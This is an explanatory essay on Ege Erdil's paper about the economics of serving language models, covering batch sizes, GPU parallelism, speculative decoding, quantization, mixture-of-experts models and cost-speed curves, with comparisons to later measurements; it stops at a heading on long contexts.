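# Ege Erdil's model of how fast language models can be served, and at what cost

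## What the paper asks, and how one GPU serves a model

A large language model continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer such a model to the public run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many multiplications at once, and every reply occupies some of those chips for a while. Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. Ege Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates how quickly inference can go for a single user and what each speed costs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published the paper in June 2025, and Erdil released the code that reproduces its results.

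Erdil wanted a theoretical limit on performance for serving a whole language model, similar to the "roofline" that programmers use to judge kernels, the small routines that run on a single GPU. To find the roofline, they calculate how long the chip needs at full speed to do the arithmetic, and how long it needs to move the data to and from memory. No kernel can finish faster than the longer of these two times, so if one takes much longer, its code is probably at fault. No one had published such a limit for serving a whole model. Erdil found earlier work either too practical, with measurements of software but no theoretical best to compare them with, or too theoretical, with too little about actual hardware to guide anyone who had to pay for it. Erdil suspected that AI labs had worked out their own limits and kept them private. A month later, Kozyrakis (2025), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, worked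 out comparable limits in *Efficient LLM Inference*.

A few years before the paper, a model was fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. When Epoch AI announced the paper, it called that standard obsolete because models now work in agentic loops, calling tools and reading the results over many steps. Nobody reads along at each step, and every delay lengthens the job. By April 2026, some companies were charging about six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope* (2026) opens with this pricing. In the interview, Pope, a chip designer formerly at Google, derives much of the same theory on a blackboard.

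### One token at a time

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers fixed during training. To produce a token, the GPU multiplies a numerical form of the text so far by matrices of weights, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

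The model has to generate its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel. Because of this difference, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the two phases separately, as "prefill" for the prompt and "decode" for the output. Erdil's paper is mostly about decode.

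Each decoding step uses all of the model's weights. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, but the H100, the NVIDIA chip in most of Erdil's examples, has only about 50 megabytes of cache near its arithmetic units. The chip must therefore read the weights from its main memory at every step. The rate of this transfer, called the memory bandwidth, is 3.3 terabytes per second on an H100, so reading 16 gigabytes takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, 16 billion operations in all, and an H100 can do 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With one user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

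The remedy is to serve many requests from one read. Once a weight has arrived, the GPU can apply it to 200 requests before fetching the next one. The batch size is the number of requests that advance by one token together. With batching, "tokens per second" can mean either the speed of each request, called serial speed, or the total output across all requests. If 200 requests each advance by 206 tokens per second, the serial speed is 206 tokens per second and the total output is about 41,000. The person or agent waiting for an answer notices the serial speed, but the revenue that pays for the chip depends on total output.

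### The best batch for one GPU

How large should the batch be? Write N for the number of parameters, p for the bytes that each one occupies, B for memory bandwidth, C for the chip's arithmetic operations per second, and b for the batch size. Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds, however many requests share the read. The arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds, which grows with every request added. A GPU can fetch the next weights while it works on the present ones, so Erdil takes the longer of the two times:

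token latency = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

Serial speed is one divided by this. For the cost, divide the latency by the number of requests that share it:

GPU-seconds per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

While the batch is small, the first term is the larger one in both formulas. Adding a request then delays nobody and makes everyone's tokens cheaper. Once the batch is large the second term takes over, and each further request slows all the others while the cost per token stays where it was. The change comes where the two times are equal, pN/B = 2Nb/C. N cancels, which leaves the critical batch size:

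b* = pC/(2B)

For an H100 with 16-bit weights, p is 2 bytes, so b* is 2 × 10^15 divided by 2 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 300. Since N cancels out, b* is the same for small and large dense models.

The table below applies the formulas to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on one H100 at Erdil's assumed rent of two dollars an hour.

| Batch size | Token latency | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Total output (tokens/s) | Utilization | GPU cost per million tokens |
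|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 206 | 0.3% | $2.69 |
| 30 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 6,200 | 10% | $0.09 |
| 303 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 62,500 | 100% | $0.009 |
| 606 | 9.7 ms | 103 | 62,500 | 100% | $0.009 |

A batch of 30 gives users the same speed as a batch of 303, but each token costs ten times as much. A batch of 606 halves everyone's speed without lowering the cost per token, so the operator would do better to rent a second GPU and run 303 requests on each. The best batch size on one GPU is therefore b*, or as close to it as the number of customers allows.

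Real chips fall short of these ceilings. Later in the paper, Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its rated arithmetic and 75% of its rated bandwidth. That would lower the 206 tokens per second to about 155 but barely change b*, which depends only on the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. The formula is also optimistic because it takes the longer of the times for computing and loading weights instead of their sum. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) defends the same shortcut, arguing that one time is usually much longer than the other, so the sum would barely differ, and that when they are close, the chip can load one layer's weights while computing with another's. The shortcut is least reliable at b*, where the two times are equal and a chip that could not overlap them would take twice as long as the formula predicts. Pope said in 2026 that operators tend to run somewhat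 above the balance point, perhaps at two or three times the calculated batch, because real efficiencies fall short of the roofline.

b* depends on the chip only through the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Pope puts the resulting number at around 300 on most GPUs and calls it reasonably stable across recent NVIDIA generations. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the number varies somewhat more than Pope suggests. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such chips, notes that the ratio rose from the A100 to its successor, the H100, so memory bandwidth limits a larger share of decoding than before. For NVIDIA's newer GB200 and GB300 racks at four bits per weight, the specifications that Epoch AI lists give about 310 and 470.

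Erdil starts by assuming a dense model and short texts, and the critical batch changes if either assumption fails. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the requests in a large batch together use nearly all of them. The GPU therefore reads about as much from memory as it would for a dense model of the same total size but does less arithmetic, so the critical batch grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, Pope counted experts and got two to three thousand requests. The parameter counts he quotes, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, would give roughly 5,700.

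For every new token, the GPU must also reread the KV cache, a stored record of the request's earlier tokens. Each request has its own cache, so batching does not spread this reading across requests. Longer texts add arithmetic as well as reading, so they don't always call for larger batches. Epoch AI calculated the balance between the two for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips that handles prompts and outputs together. Larger batches stopped helping at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, and at only 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

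Batching requests need not delay them for long. Pope compares it to running trains on a timetable. A pass starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, even if the batch isn't full. A request that just misses one pass waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next to start, then another 20 for it to finish.

### Adding more GPUs

In data parallelism, an operator with several GPUs puts a complete copy of the model on each and divides the users among them. Two copies produce twice the total output, but no user gets text any faster, because each request still runs on one GPU.

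Tensor parallelism can speed up a single request by splitting every weight matrix into slices and giving each GPU one slice. With eight GPUs, each reads an eighth of the weights at the same time, so in principle a pass takes an eighth as long. But each GPU then holds only part of every result. Several times in every layer, the GPUs have to exchange their partial results and add them up before the calculation can continue, a step called an all-reduce.

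The third arrangement, pipeline parallelism, divides the model by layers. The first GPU might hold layers 1 to 40 and the second layers 41 to 80. Each token still passes through all the layers in order, so the pipeline doesn't make it faster. To keep every stage busy, the operator must also split the requests into as many smaller batches as there are stages, so fewer requests share each read of the weights. Pipelines are useful in training because the alternative, running more copies of the model, requires a lot of communication to keep the copies identical. Copies that only answer requests don't need to exchange updates. Erdil concludes that a pipeline is worth using for inference only when the model would not otherwise fit in memory.

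Memory capacity sets the minimum number of GPUs. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least two. Beyond that minimum, capacity rarely limits a fast service. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, so if it generates more than 41 tokens per second for each request, it can't read all of its memory for every token, and extra capacity would go unused.

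### Earlier calculations, and two questions

Erdil had already written about the imbalance between arithmetic and memory in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a post that was online by September 2023. Its example is a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters on 20 H100s, the fewest that can hold it. Reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the chips run at 0.2% utilization. Serving a hundred users together raises that to about 20%. Erdil concluded that if a service needs 1,000 simultaneous users to keep its chips busy, and each user is active for ten minutes a day, it needs about 144,000 users in total, and perhaps a million to be reliable around the clock, so hobbyists could hardly compete with it on cost.

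The argument is right in direction, but the post's figures balance at 500 requests rather than 1,000, because each parameter takes two operations and the 1,000 includes only one. With the later paper's figure of about 300, the minimum falls to roughly 44,000 users. A large company easily has that many, so batching alone protects large companies less than the post suggests, at least for dense models.

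Pope and colleagues at Google had already separated "memory time" from "compute time" in order to serve PaLM, a dense model of 540 billion parameters, and had reduced its latency to 29 milliseconds per token on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Their results also show how much the one-chip formula leaves out. Dividing both of its terms by 64 does not change their ratio, so the formula still predicts a utilization, which is about 56% for their fast setting with 64 requests and 100% for their cheap setting with 512. They measured 14% and 33%. Ordinary inefficiency accounts for some of the difference, but chips that share a calculation also have to communicate, and Pope and colleagues found that communication became the bottleneck as they added chips.

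Erdil opens the paper with two questions that depend on this missing time. Suppose a company serves Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on a DGX H100, a machine with eight H100s. Each request receives 70 tokens per second and utilization is 15%, which implies about 120 requests at a time. Is that good, or could the company raise either speed or utilization without lowering the other? The one-GPU formula, spread over eight chips, would give 189 tokens per second at full utilization, but only because it omits the time the chips spend exchanging data.

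The other question is why nobody serves these models much faster. It arises because Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) argues that an operator could quadruple a model's speed for every halving of utilization by spreading the work over eight times as many GPUs.

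## Finding the fastest speed a model can reach

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Steinhardt starts from the fact that a matrix multiplication has three dimensions (the two sides of the weight matrix and the batch), while its inputs and output have only two each. If an operator uses eight times as many GPUs to halve each GPU's share along all three dimensions, each GPU has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data to read and exchange. If moving data takes most of the time, the multiplication finishes four times as fast. Using eight times the GPUs for a quarter of the time halves utilization and doubles the cost of each token. The operator can then repeat the step. In general, Steinhardt concludes, dividing utilization by k multiplies speed by k².

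Even before any such trade, Steinhardt expected high speeds. Each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds on A100 GPUs, so the 160 that DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs in sequence would take about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second. In 2024, the fastest service on NVIDIA chips ran Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, at about 150 tokens per second. Erdil's model includes latency, which Steinhardt had noted would eventually end the gains but left out of the scaling argument.

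### The delay of each exchange

An all-reduce takes some minimum time, however little data the GPUs send. Erdil models the GPUs as passing messages around a ring. With R GPUs, adding everything up takes R − 1 hops, and distributing the totals takes another R − 1. Each hop takes about a microsecond with NVIDIA's fastest protocol.

When an operator splits a weight matrix along both dimensions, the GPUs form a grid and each sum runs along only one row or column, so R is smaller than the number of GPUs in the instance. In a square grid of G GPUs, R is √G, and an all-reduce takes about 2 µs × (√G − 1), which is 2 µs for 4 GPUs and 14 µs for 64.

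Each layer needs four of these in sequence. Attention, the part of a layer that relates a token to earlier ones, involves two multiplications that have to wait for each other, and the feedforward block after it involves two more. If L is the number of layers and t the delay per hop, and the batch is no larger than the critical size, then

token latency = 4L · 2t(√G − 1) + pN/(GB)

The second term is the time to read the weights, now divided among G GPUs. Spreading a model over four times as many GPUs cuts the reading time to a quarter, but each exchange takes slightly more than twice as long. Eventually the added exchange time exceeds the reading time saved, and more GPUs make the model slower, regardless of budget.

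### The optimal number of GPUs

Token latency is lowest where one more GPU would add as much exchange time as it saves in reading time. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives

G* = ( pN / (4LtB) )^(2/3)

minimum latency = 3 · (4Lt)^(2/3) · (pN/B)^(1/3) − 8Lt

The fastest speed depends only on pN/B, the time a single GPU would need to read all the weights, and 4Lt, the delay of one hop in every exchange of a pass. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, a GPU reads 140 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes per second, which takes 42.4 milliseconds. With 80 layers, the hop delay totals 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio of the two times is about 133, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives the number of GPUs, 26. On 26 GPUs, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and the 320 exchanges take 2.6, so a token takes about 4.3 milliseconds. Erdil's figure is 234 tokens per second.

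| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanges | Token latency | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.6 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

The peak is fairly flat, and 16 GPUs give 93% of the top speed. The exchanges lower the maximum speed from 189 to 155 tokens per second on the eight H100s in Erdil's opening question.

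Erdil did the same calculation for five models on H100s with 16-bit weights. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so the entry for that model relies on a 2023 report about it.

| Model | Optimal number of GPUs | Maximum serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |

The PaLM figure is too low by the paper's own reasoning. PaLM computes attention and the feedforward block in parallel, which Erdil says can reduce the four exchanges per layer to two. With two, the formula gives about 135 tokens per second instead of 86. Pope and colleagues measured a smaller benefit, finding that running the two parts in sequence raised PaLM's latency by 14%. However, they tested it with 512 requests at once, where the amount of data sent matters as well as the delay.

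A model could exceed these maximums. The formula assumes that GPUs sit idle during an exchange, but they could load the next layer's weights into cache while they wait. Erdil points out that 35 H100s together have enough cache for a whole layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. If they could do all the loading while they waited, those 35 GPUs would produce about 318 tokens per second.

### Rules of thumb, and how well they hold

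For large models, the last term of the minimum latency is small, and dropping it leaves 3 · (4Lt)^(2/3) · (pN/B)^(1/3). Latency is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth cuts latency by about 20%. Halving the delay of each hop cuts it by 37%. (With the dropped term included, the figures for Llama 3 70B are 24% and 35%.) The benefit of faster memory is limited because the operator could already get more bandwidth by adding GPUs, but the exchanges between GPUs made this unattractive.

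Increasing a model's depth slows it more than increasing its width. Doubling the number of layers doubles the latency, while doubling the width of every layer, which quadruples the parameters, raises it by only 59%. If developers increase depth in proportion to the fourth root of model size, as DeepMind roughly did in the family of models that includes Chinchilla, a dense model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count.

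Erdil tests this rule on the lowest latencies that Pope and colleagues reached with PaLM, which he reads from their chart as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. These predictions are close, but they don't independently confirm the rule, because Pope and colleagues had already estimated an approximate square-root relationship from the same chart.

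The other test uses speeds that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, recorded in 2024. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the speeds of the leading providers using NVIDIA hardware. But the rule fits these speeds better than the formula it is based on. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and the 8B model has 32, a bigger difference than the fourth-root scaling assumed in the rule would give. The formula therefore predicts that the 8B model is 4.1 times as fast, while the providers' speeds differed by a factor of 2.7.

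Fixed overheads probably explain much of this. In the more complete model later in the paper, starting an all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds before any data moves, and launching each calculation takes another 4. Adding both to every exchange lowers the small model's maximum from 966 to about 414 tokens per second and the large one's from 234 to about 130. Erdil warns against putting too much weight on the square-root rule. Several things he left out should make large models even slower, and he thinks they happen to cancel.

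Groq's chips allow a test of whether speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. They keep the weights in memory on the chip and read them at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil found Groq generally two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA service. Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog tracks model speeds, noted consistent figures in July 2024: 1,050 and 330 tokens per second for Groq's versions of the two Llama 3 models. But each Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would fill about 600 of them, arranged as a pipeline. The formula describes a rather different machine, so some of the agreement may be luck.

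Later measurements support Erdil's assumption of one microsecond per hop. *flash-comm* (2026) measured small all-reduces on eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs at 3.5 microseconds with the best existing software and 3.3 with its own. Erdil's simple formula gives 3.7 for eight GPUs, while the version with fixed overheads gives about 9. Small instances also need fewer exchanges than he assumes. Ordinary tensor parallelism, as *SiFAR* (2026) describes it, uses two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feedforward block. Erdil acknowledges this in a footnote, but uses four because his optimal instances are large enough to need the grid.

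### Going faster on the same chips

So far, each token has required its own pass through the model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how to get several tokens from one pass without changing the output. A small, fast model proposes the next k tokens one by one, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. It can check them in parallel because the tokens are already known, as they are in a prompt. This pass takes hardly longer than a pass for one token, as long as most of the time goes to reading from memory and exchanging data rather than to arithmetic.

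The check compares the two models' probabilities for each proposed token. If the large model gives the token probability P and the small one gave it Q, the software accepts it with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model underrated. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the small model gives them 80% and 20% while the large one gives them 60% and 40%. The software accepts the first word three times in four when it is proposed, so that word appears in 80% × 3/4 = 60% of cases. The rejections, 20% of all cases, go to the second word and raise its share from 20% to 40%, so both words appear with exactly the large model's probabilities.

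If each proposal has the same chance a of acceptance, a round yields (1 − a^k)/(1 − a) tokens on average, and

mean latency per token = (1 − a)(T + k·S) / (1 − a^k)

where T and S are the times for one pass of the large and the small model. Take Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B as the proposer, at their maximum speeds of 234 and 966 tokens per second, so that T is 4.3 milliseconds and S is 1.0. With a = 80% and five proposals, a round takes 9.4 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens. That comes to about 356 tokens per second, a gain of 52%. More than five proposals would slow things down again, because the later ones rarely survive. The formula is slightly pessimistic, since the large model's pass also provides a free extra token whenever it accepts every proposal.

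An acceptance rate of 80% is plausible. Erdil estimated rates of 70% to 90% within the Llama family from the token probabilities that public services return. Leviathan and colleagues had measured speedups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model. Erdil's complete model, which also takes cost into account, gives these results for 16-bit weights:

| Model | Speculative decoding | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Batch size |
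|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | no | 69 | $0.52 | 8 | 127 |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 95 | $0.51 | 6 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 35 | $6.54 | 31 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 71 | $7.33 | 23 | 26 |

The paper's text gives a 66% speed gain for Llama 3 70B at a fixed cost, but the table shows a 38% gain with the cost almost unchanged. The larger model doubles its speed at a 12% higher price. It gains more because the small proposer, which is the same for both models, is much faster relative to the larger one. The batches shrink because each request now has several tokens to check, which uses up the spare arithmetic capacity sooner.

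Storing the weights in fewer bits also raises the speed. Halving the bytes per weight has the same effect as doubling memory bandwidth, so by the cube-root rule it should make the language model 26% faster. In Erdil's complete model, Llama 3 70B goes from 83 tokens per second at 16 bits to 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits, gains of 19% and 23%. The cost per million tokens falls from $0.70 to $0.37 to $0.23, and the instance shrinks from 13 GPUs to 7 to 4. By comparison, Pope and colleagues measured a 29% gain in speed when they switched PaLM 540B from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, which cut the time per token from 36.9 milliseconds to 28.5 without noticeable loss of quality.

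### Is the limit the network or the memory?

In Patel's interview, Reiner Pope derives the lower bound on latency from memory alone, as the time needed to read all the weights. This equals the size of the weights divided by the combined memory bandwidth of all the GPUs in a rack (72 in NVIDIA's current design), so models can run faster on bigger racks.

Pope, unlike Erdil, assumes that exchanges within a rack involve no delay. He counts delay only between racks, where he guesses a few milliseconds per hop and says he could be off by a factor of ten. If 72 H100s shared Llama 3 70B, Pope's assumption would give a minimum time of 0.6 milliseconds per token, or about 1,700 tokens per second, while Erdil's formula gives 186 tokens per second.

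Pope can ignore the delay in his 20-millisecond passes because 320 exchanges at 3.5 microseconds each add up to only 1.1 milliseconds. At one token every two milliseconds, the same exchanges would take more than half the time. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) supports Erdil on this point. It found that when a model was split across up to eight GPUs, decoding used only about a quarter of the bandwidth of the links between them, because delay limited its speed.

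However, much of the delay arises inside the GPUs. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one request on a single GPU, so there were no exchanges between GPUs. An L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81% of its rated bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's rated bandwidth but was less than four times as fast.

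Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, find the same gap on a larger machine. They attribute it to the way GPUs normally run a model, as thousands of small programs that each have to start, synchronize and finish. They tested TileRT, software that merges the whole decoding step into one continuously running program, so that reading, calculating and exchanging data overlap. On eight B200 GPUs it generated 494 tokens per second with GLM-5.1, an open Chinese mixture-of-experts model, against 136 for the best conventional software at the same 8-bit precision. The time needed to read the active weights would limit the speed to about 1,500 tokens per second. (The paper's limit of 3,047 is for 4-bit weights.) TileRT therefore reaches about a third of the maximum speed set by memory, compared with a tenth for conventional software, but it serves only one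 request at a time.

Erdil is right that fixed delays, rather than memory bandwidth, limit the speed of the fastest GPU services. He attributes most of the delay to communication between GPUs, but these measurements suggest that much of it comes from the overhead of running many small programs. Software can remove some of that overhead, so his maximum speeds reflect the GPUs and programs of 2024 more than a permanent limit.

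The top speed depends heavily on the delay of each exchange between chips. Kozyrakis and others at NVIDIA assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds even among 128 chips, where Erdil's formula gives about 21. With delays this short, adding chips keeps raising the speed. Changing only the delay in Erdil's formula to 1.5 microseconds raises the speed of Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s from about 144 to about 1,230 tokens per second. The NVIDIA researchers get 2,100 for 128 chips because they also assume fewer exchanges, 8-bit weights and slightly faster memory. With memory ten or more times as fast, the speed depends mainly on the delay of the exchanges. They also find that hardware alone won't bring models of 70 billion parameters and more to 10,000 tokens per second. That would take smaller models, shorter contexts, or algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel.

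Specialized chips have gone well past Erdil's figures for GPUs. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, which shortens the time spent both reading from memory and exchanging data between chips. It was serving Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens per second by October 2024, as Willison recorded at the time. In February 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model, on Cerebras hardware at 1,000 tokens per second, and raised the speed above 1,200 nine days later. That same month, a startup called Taalas reached 17,000 tokens per second with a custom chip that implements one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in hardware, with weights cut to 3 and 6 bits.

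## Finding what a given speed costs

In the simple formula, serving at the minimum latency costs only three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. The delay per hop cancels when the optimal number of GPUs is multiplied by the minimum latency, leaving out its small last term, and the product is 3pN/B GPU-seconds for each step of the whole batch. The b* = pC/(2B) requests in the batch share that time, so each token takes 3 × 2N/C GPU-seconds, where 2N/C is the time for the arithmetic alone. For Llama 3 70B at 234 tokens per second, the exact figures are $0.20 per million tokens in total and $0.08 for the arithmetic.

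Real services pay far more than that for speed. Erdil attributes the error to assuming unlimited network bandwidth, which would make an exchange take the same time however much data the GPUs send. But every request in the batch adds partial results to every exchange. With 100 requests and vectors of 10,000 numbers, sending these results takes about 16 microseconds per exchange. Over the 320 exchanges of an 80-layer model, that comes to about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the simple formula allows for the entire token.

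### The complete model

The corrected formula has three parts. With G GPUs,

token latency = fixed delays + data sent / network bandwidth + max( bytes read / (GB) , operations / (GC) )

The fixed delays are the 10.8 microseconds it takes to launch a calculation and start an exchange, plus 1.2 microseconds for each further GPU in the exchange and 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of machines. Data moves at 450 gigabytes per second per GPU inside a machine with eight H100s but at 50 between machines, and the protocol with the shortest delays halves the rate. The bytes read now include the KV cache, and the operations include attention. Erdil adds the parts together because he still assumes GPUs sit idle during an exchange. Splitting an exchange into pieces would allow some overlap, but each piece would incur the fixed delay again.

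Erdil's program tries many combinations of instance size, batch size and method of splitting the model, and keeps the cheapest one for each speed to form the cost-speed curve. The next table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on eight H100s at two dollars an hour each.

| Batch size | Fixed delays | Sending data | Reading or arithmetic | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
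|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.2 ms | 0.9 ms | 7.1 ms | 83 | $1.68 |
| 127 | 4.2 ms | 3.5 ms | 7.1 ms | 68 | $0.51 |
| 283 | 4.2 ms | 7.7 ms | 7.1 ms | 53 | $0.30 |
| 566 | 4.2 ms | 15.4 ms | 14.1 ms | 30 | $0.27 |

The critical batch size here is 283, given the 70% of rated arithmetic and 75% of rated bandwidth that Erdil expects a chip to sustain. Going from 32 requests to 283 now cuts each user's speed by more than a third, whereas in the simple model it had no effect on speed. An operator who wants a fast service therefore stops well short of the critical size. An operator who cares only about cost can go somewhat past it, because more requests share the fixed delays.

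### The company with eight H100s

The company in Erdil's opening question serves the same model on the same machine at 70 tokens per second and 15% utilization. Without speculative decoding, Erdil's program gives an optimal batch size of 127 requests, for 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens. The arithmetic would cost $0.08 at the chip's full rated speed, and 15% utilization raises that to $0.52. The company is therefore almost exactly on the curve, so changing the batch size can improve its speed or its utilization only by reducing the other. Adding speculative decoding would raise its speed to 95 tokens per second at about the same cost.

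The company comes out worse if the 15% refers to the arithmetic that a chip can sustain. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil gives the cost at full utilization as $0.11, which is the $0.08 divided by 70%. The company would then be paying about $0.74, some 40% more than necessary.

The same $0.11 explains why providers charge less for reading a prompt than for writing a reply. Erdil expects utilization of at least 50% during prefill, compared with about 17% during decoding, so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens. He found roughly this ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

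### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, or one in 32. A given expert therefore has a 31/32 chance of going unused by one request. If the requests choose independently, its chance of going unused by all b requests is (31/32)^b, and the GPUs have to read

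share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is 32 for this model. The share is 3% for one request, 64% for 32 requests and 96% for 100. A lone user thus gets a very fast model, but the first few dozen additional users each bring new weights to read, so batching saves less than it would with a dense model.

In *InferenceX v2*, a set of benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured this share on DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture. At a batch size of 32, it was about 50 to 60%, a little below the formula's result. Real requests evidently share experts more than independent ones would.

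Experts also change the traffic between GPUs. In expert parallelism, the operator puts whole experts on different GPUs, so each token's vector goes only to the GPUs that hold that token's experts, and the results come back. For DeepSeek-V3, that is at most eight GPUs, however many the instance has, whereas tensor parallelism sends more data as the instance grows. Erdil therefore assumes as much expert parallelism as possible whenever an instance has fewer GPUs than the model has experts.

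The measurements agree with Erdil's model for large batches. If an operator spreads DeepSeek R1 over 64 GPUs instead of eight, each GPU holds four experts per layer instead of 32, and each expert's weights serve eight times as many tokens per read. But Patel and colleagues found that with 16 requests or fewer, slicing every expert across all the GPUs was faster, because otherwise some GPUs received no tokens while others received too many. Erdil's formula divides the reading evenly among the GPUs, so it overestimates how well expert parallelism performs at the fast end of the curve.

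### Which speed to sell

A curve doesn't tell a provider which speed to offer. Erdil supposes that a token's value to customers is proportional to speed^α, so that competing providers end up at the point that maximizes

speed^α / price

With α = 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. At the best point, increasing speed by 1% raises the cost by α%. Customers would pay for more speed only up to that point.

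These are the settings the rule selects for α = 4, with H100s at two dollars an hour and speculative decoding:

| Model | Bits per weight | Batch size | GPUs | Cost per million tokens | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 136 | 7 | $0.27 | 107 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16 | 197 | 23 | $0.54 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 247 | 54 | $1.10 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 8 | $1.31 | 61 |
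| GPT-4 | 16 | 213 | 100 | $4.53 | 61 |

Both Llama models fit within one machine, so they avoid the slow links between machines. DeepSeek-V3 costs four times as much per token as Llama 3 70B, although it does only about half as much arithmetic. With 247 requests, the GPUs must read nearly all of its 671 billion parameters, but keeping their arithmetic units busy would take thousands of requests.

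Erdil's conclusion that the model predicts many facts about the market without being fitted to data or adjusted by hand is fair for the curves, which come from hardware specifications and a few round assumptions about efficiency, but not for the points on them. He chose α ≈ 3 because it brought the model into line with market data from 2024, then used 4 for this table without explaining why. He also added speculative decoding partly to match the data. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips sold Llama 3 70B at 150 tokens per second for $0.90, which lay beyond the curve for 8-bit weights, so Erdil inferred that the provider must be using some such technique. It may well have been, but better software for the exchanges, which he raises as a possibility in a footnote, could also explain the speed at that price.

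The tables don't fully agree with one another either. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the speculative decoding table lists 69 tokens per second at $0.52, with α = 3, while the weight precision table lists 83 tokens per second at $0.70, with α = 4. The second setting scores higher under both values of α, so the two can't both be the best points on the same curve for their respective values of α.

In February 2026, according to Patel and colleagues, a typical provider served DeepSeek R1 at about 35 tokens per second, less than a third of the speed in Erdil's table, while one provider sold a fast version at 167. A rule with a single α can't produce such a spread, and most buyers seem to value speed less than Erdil assumed.

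### Long contexts

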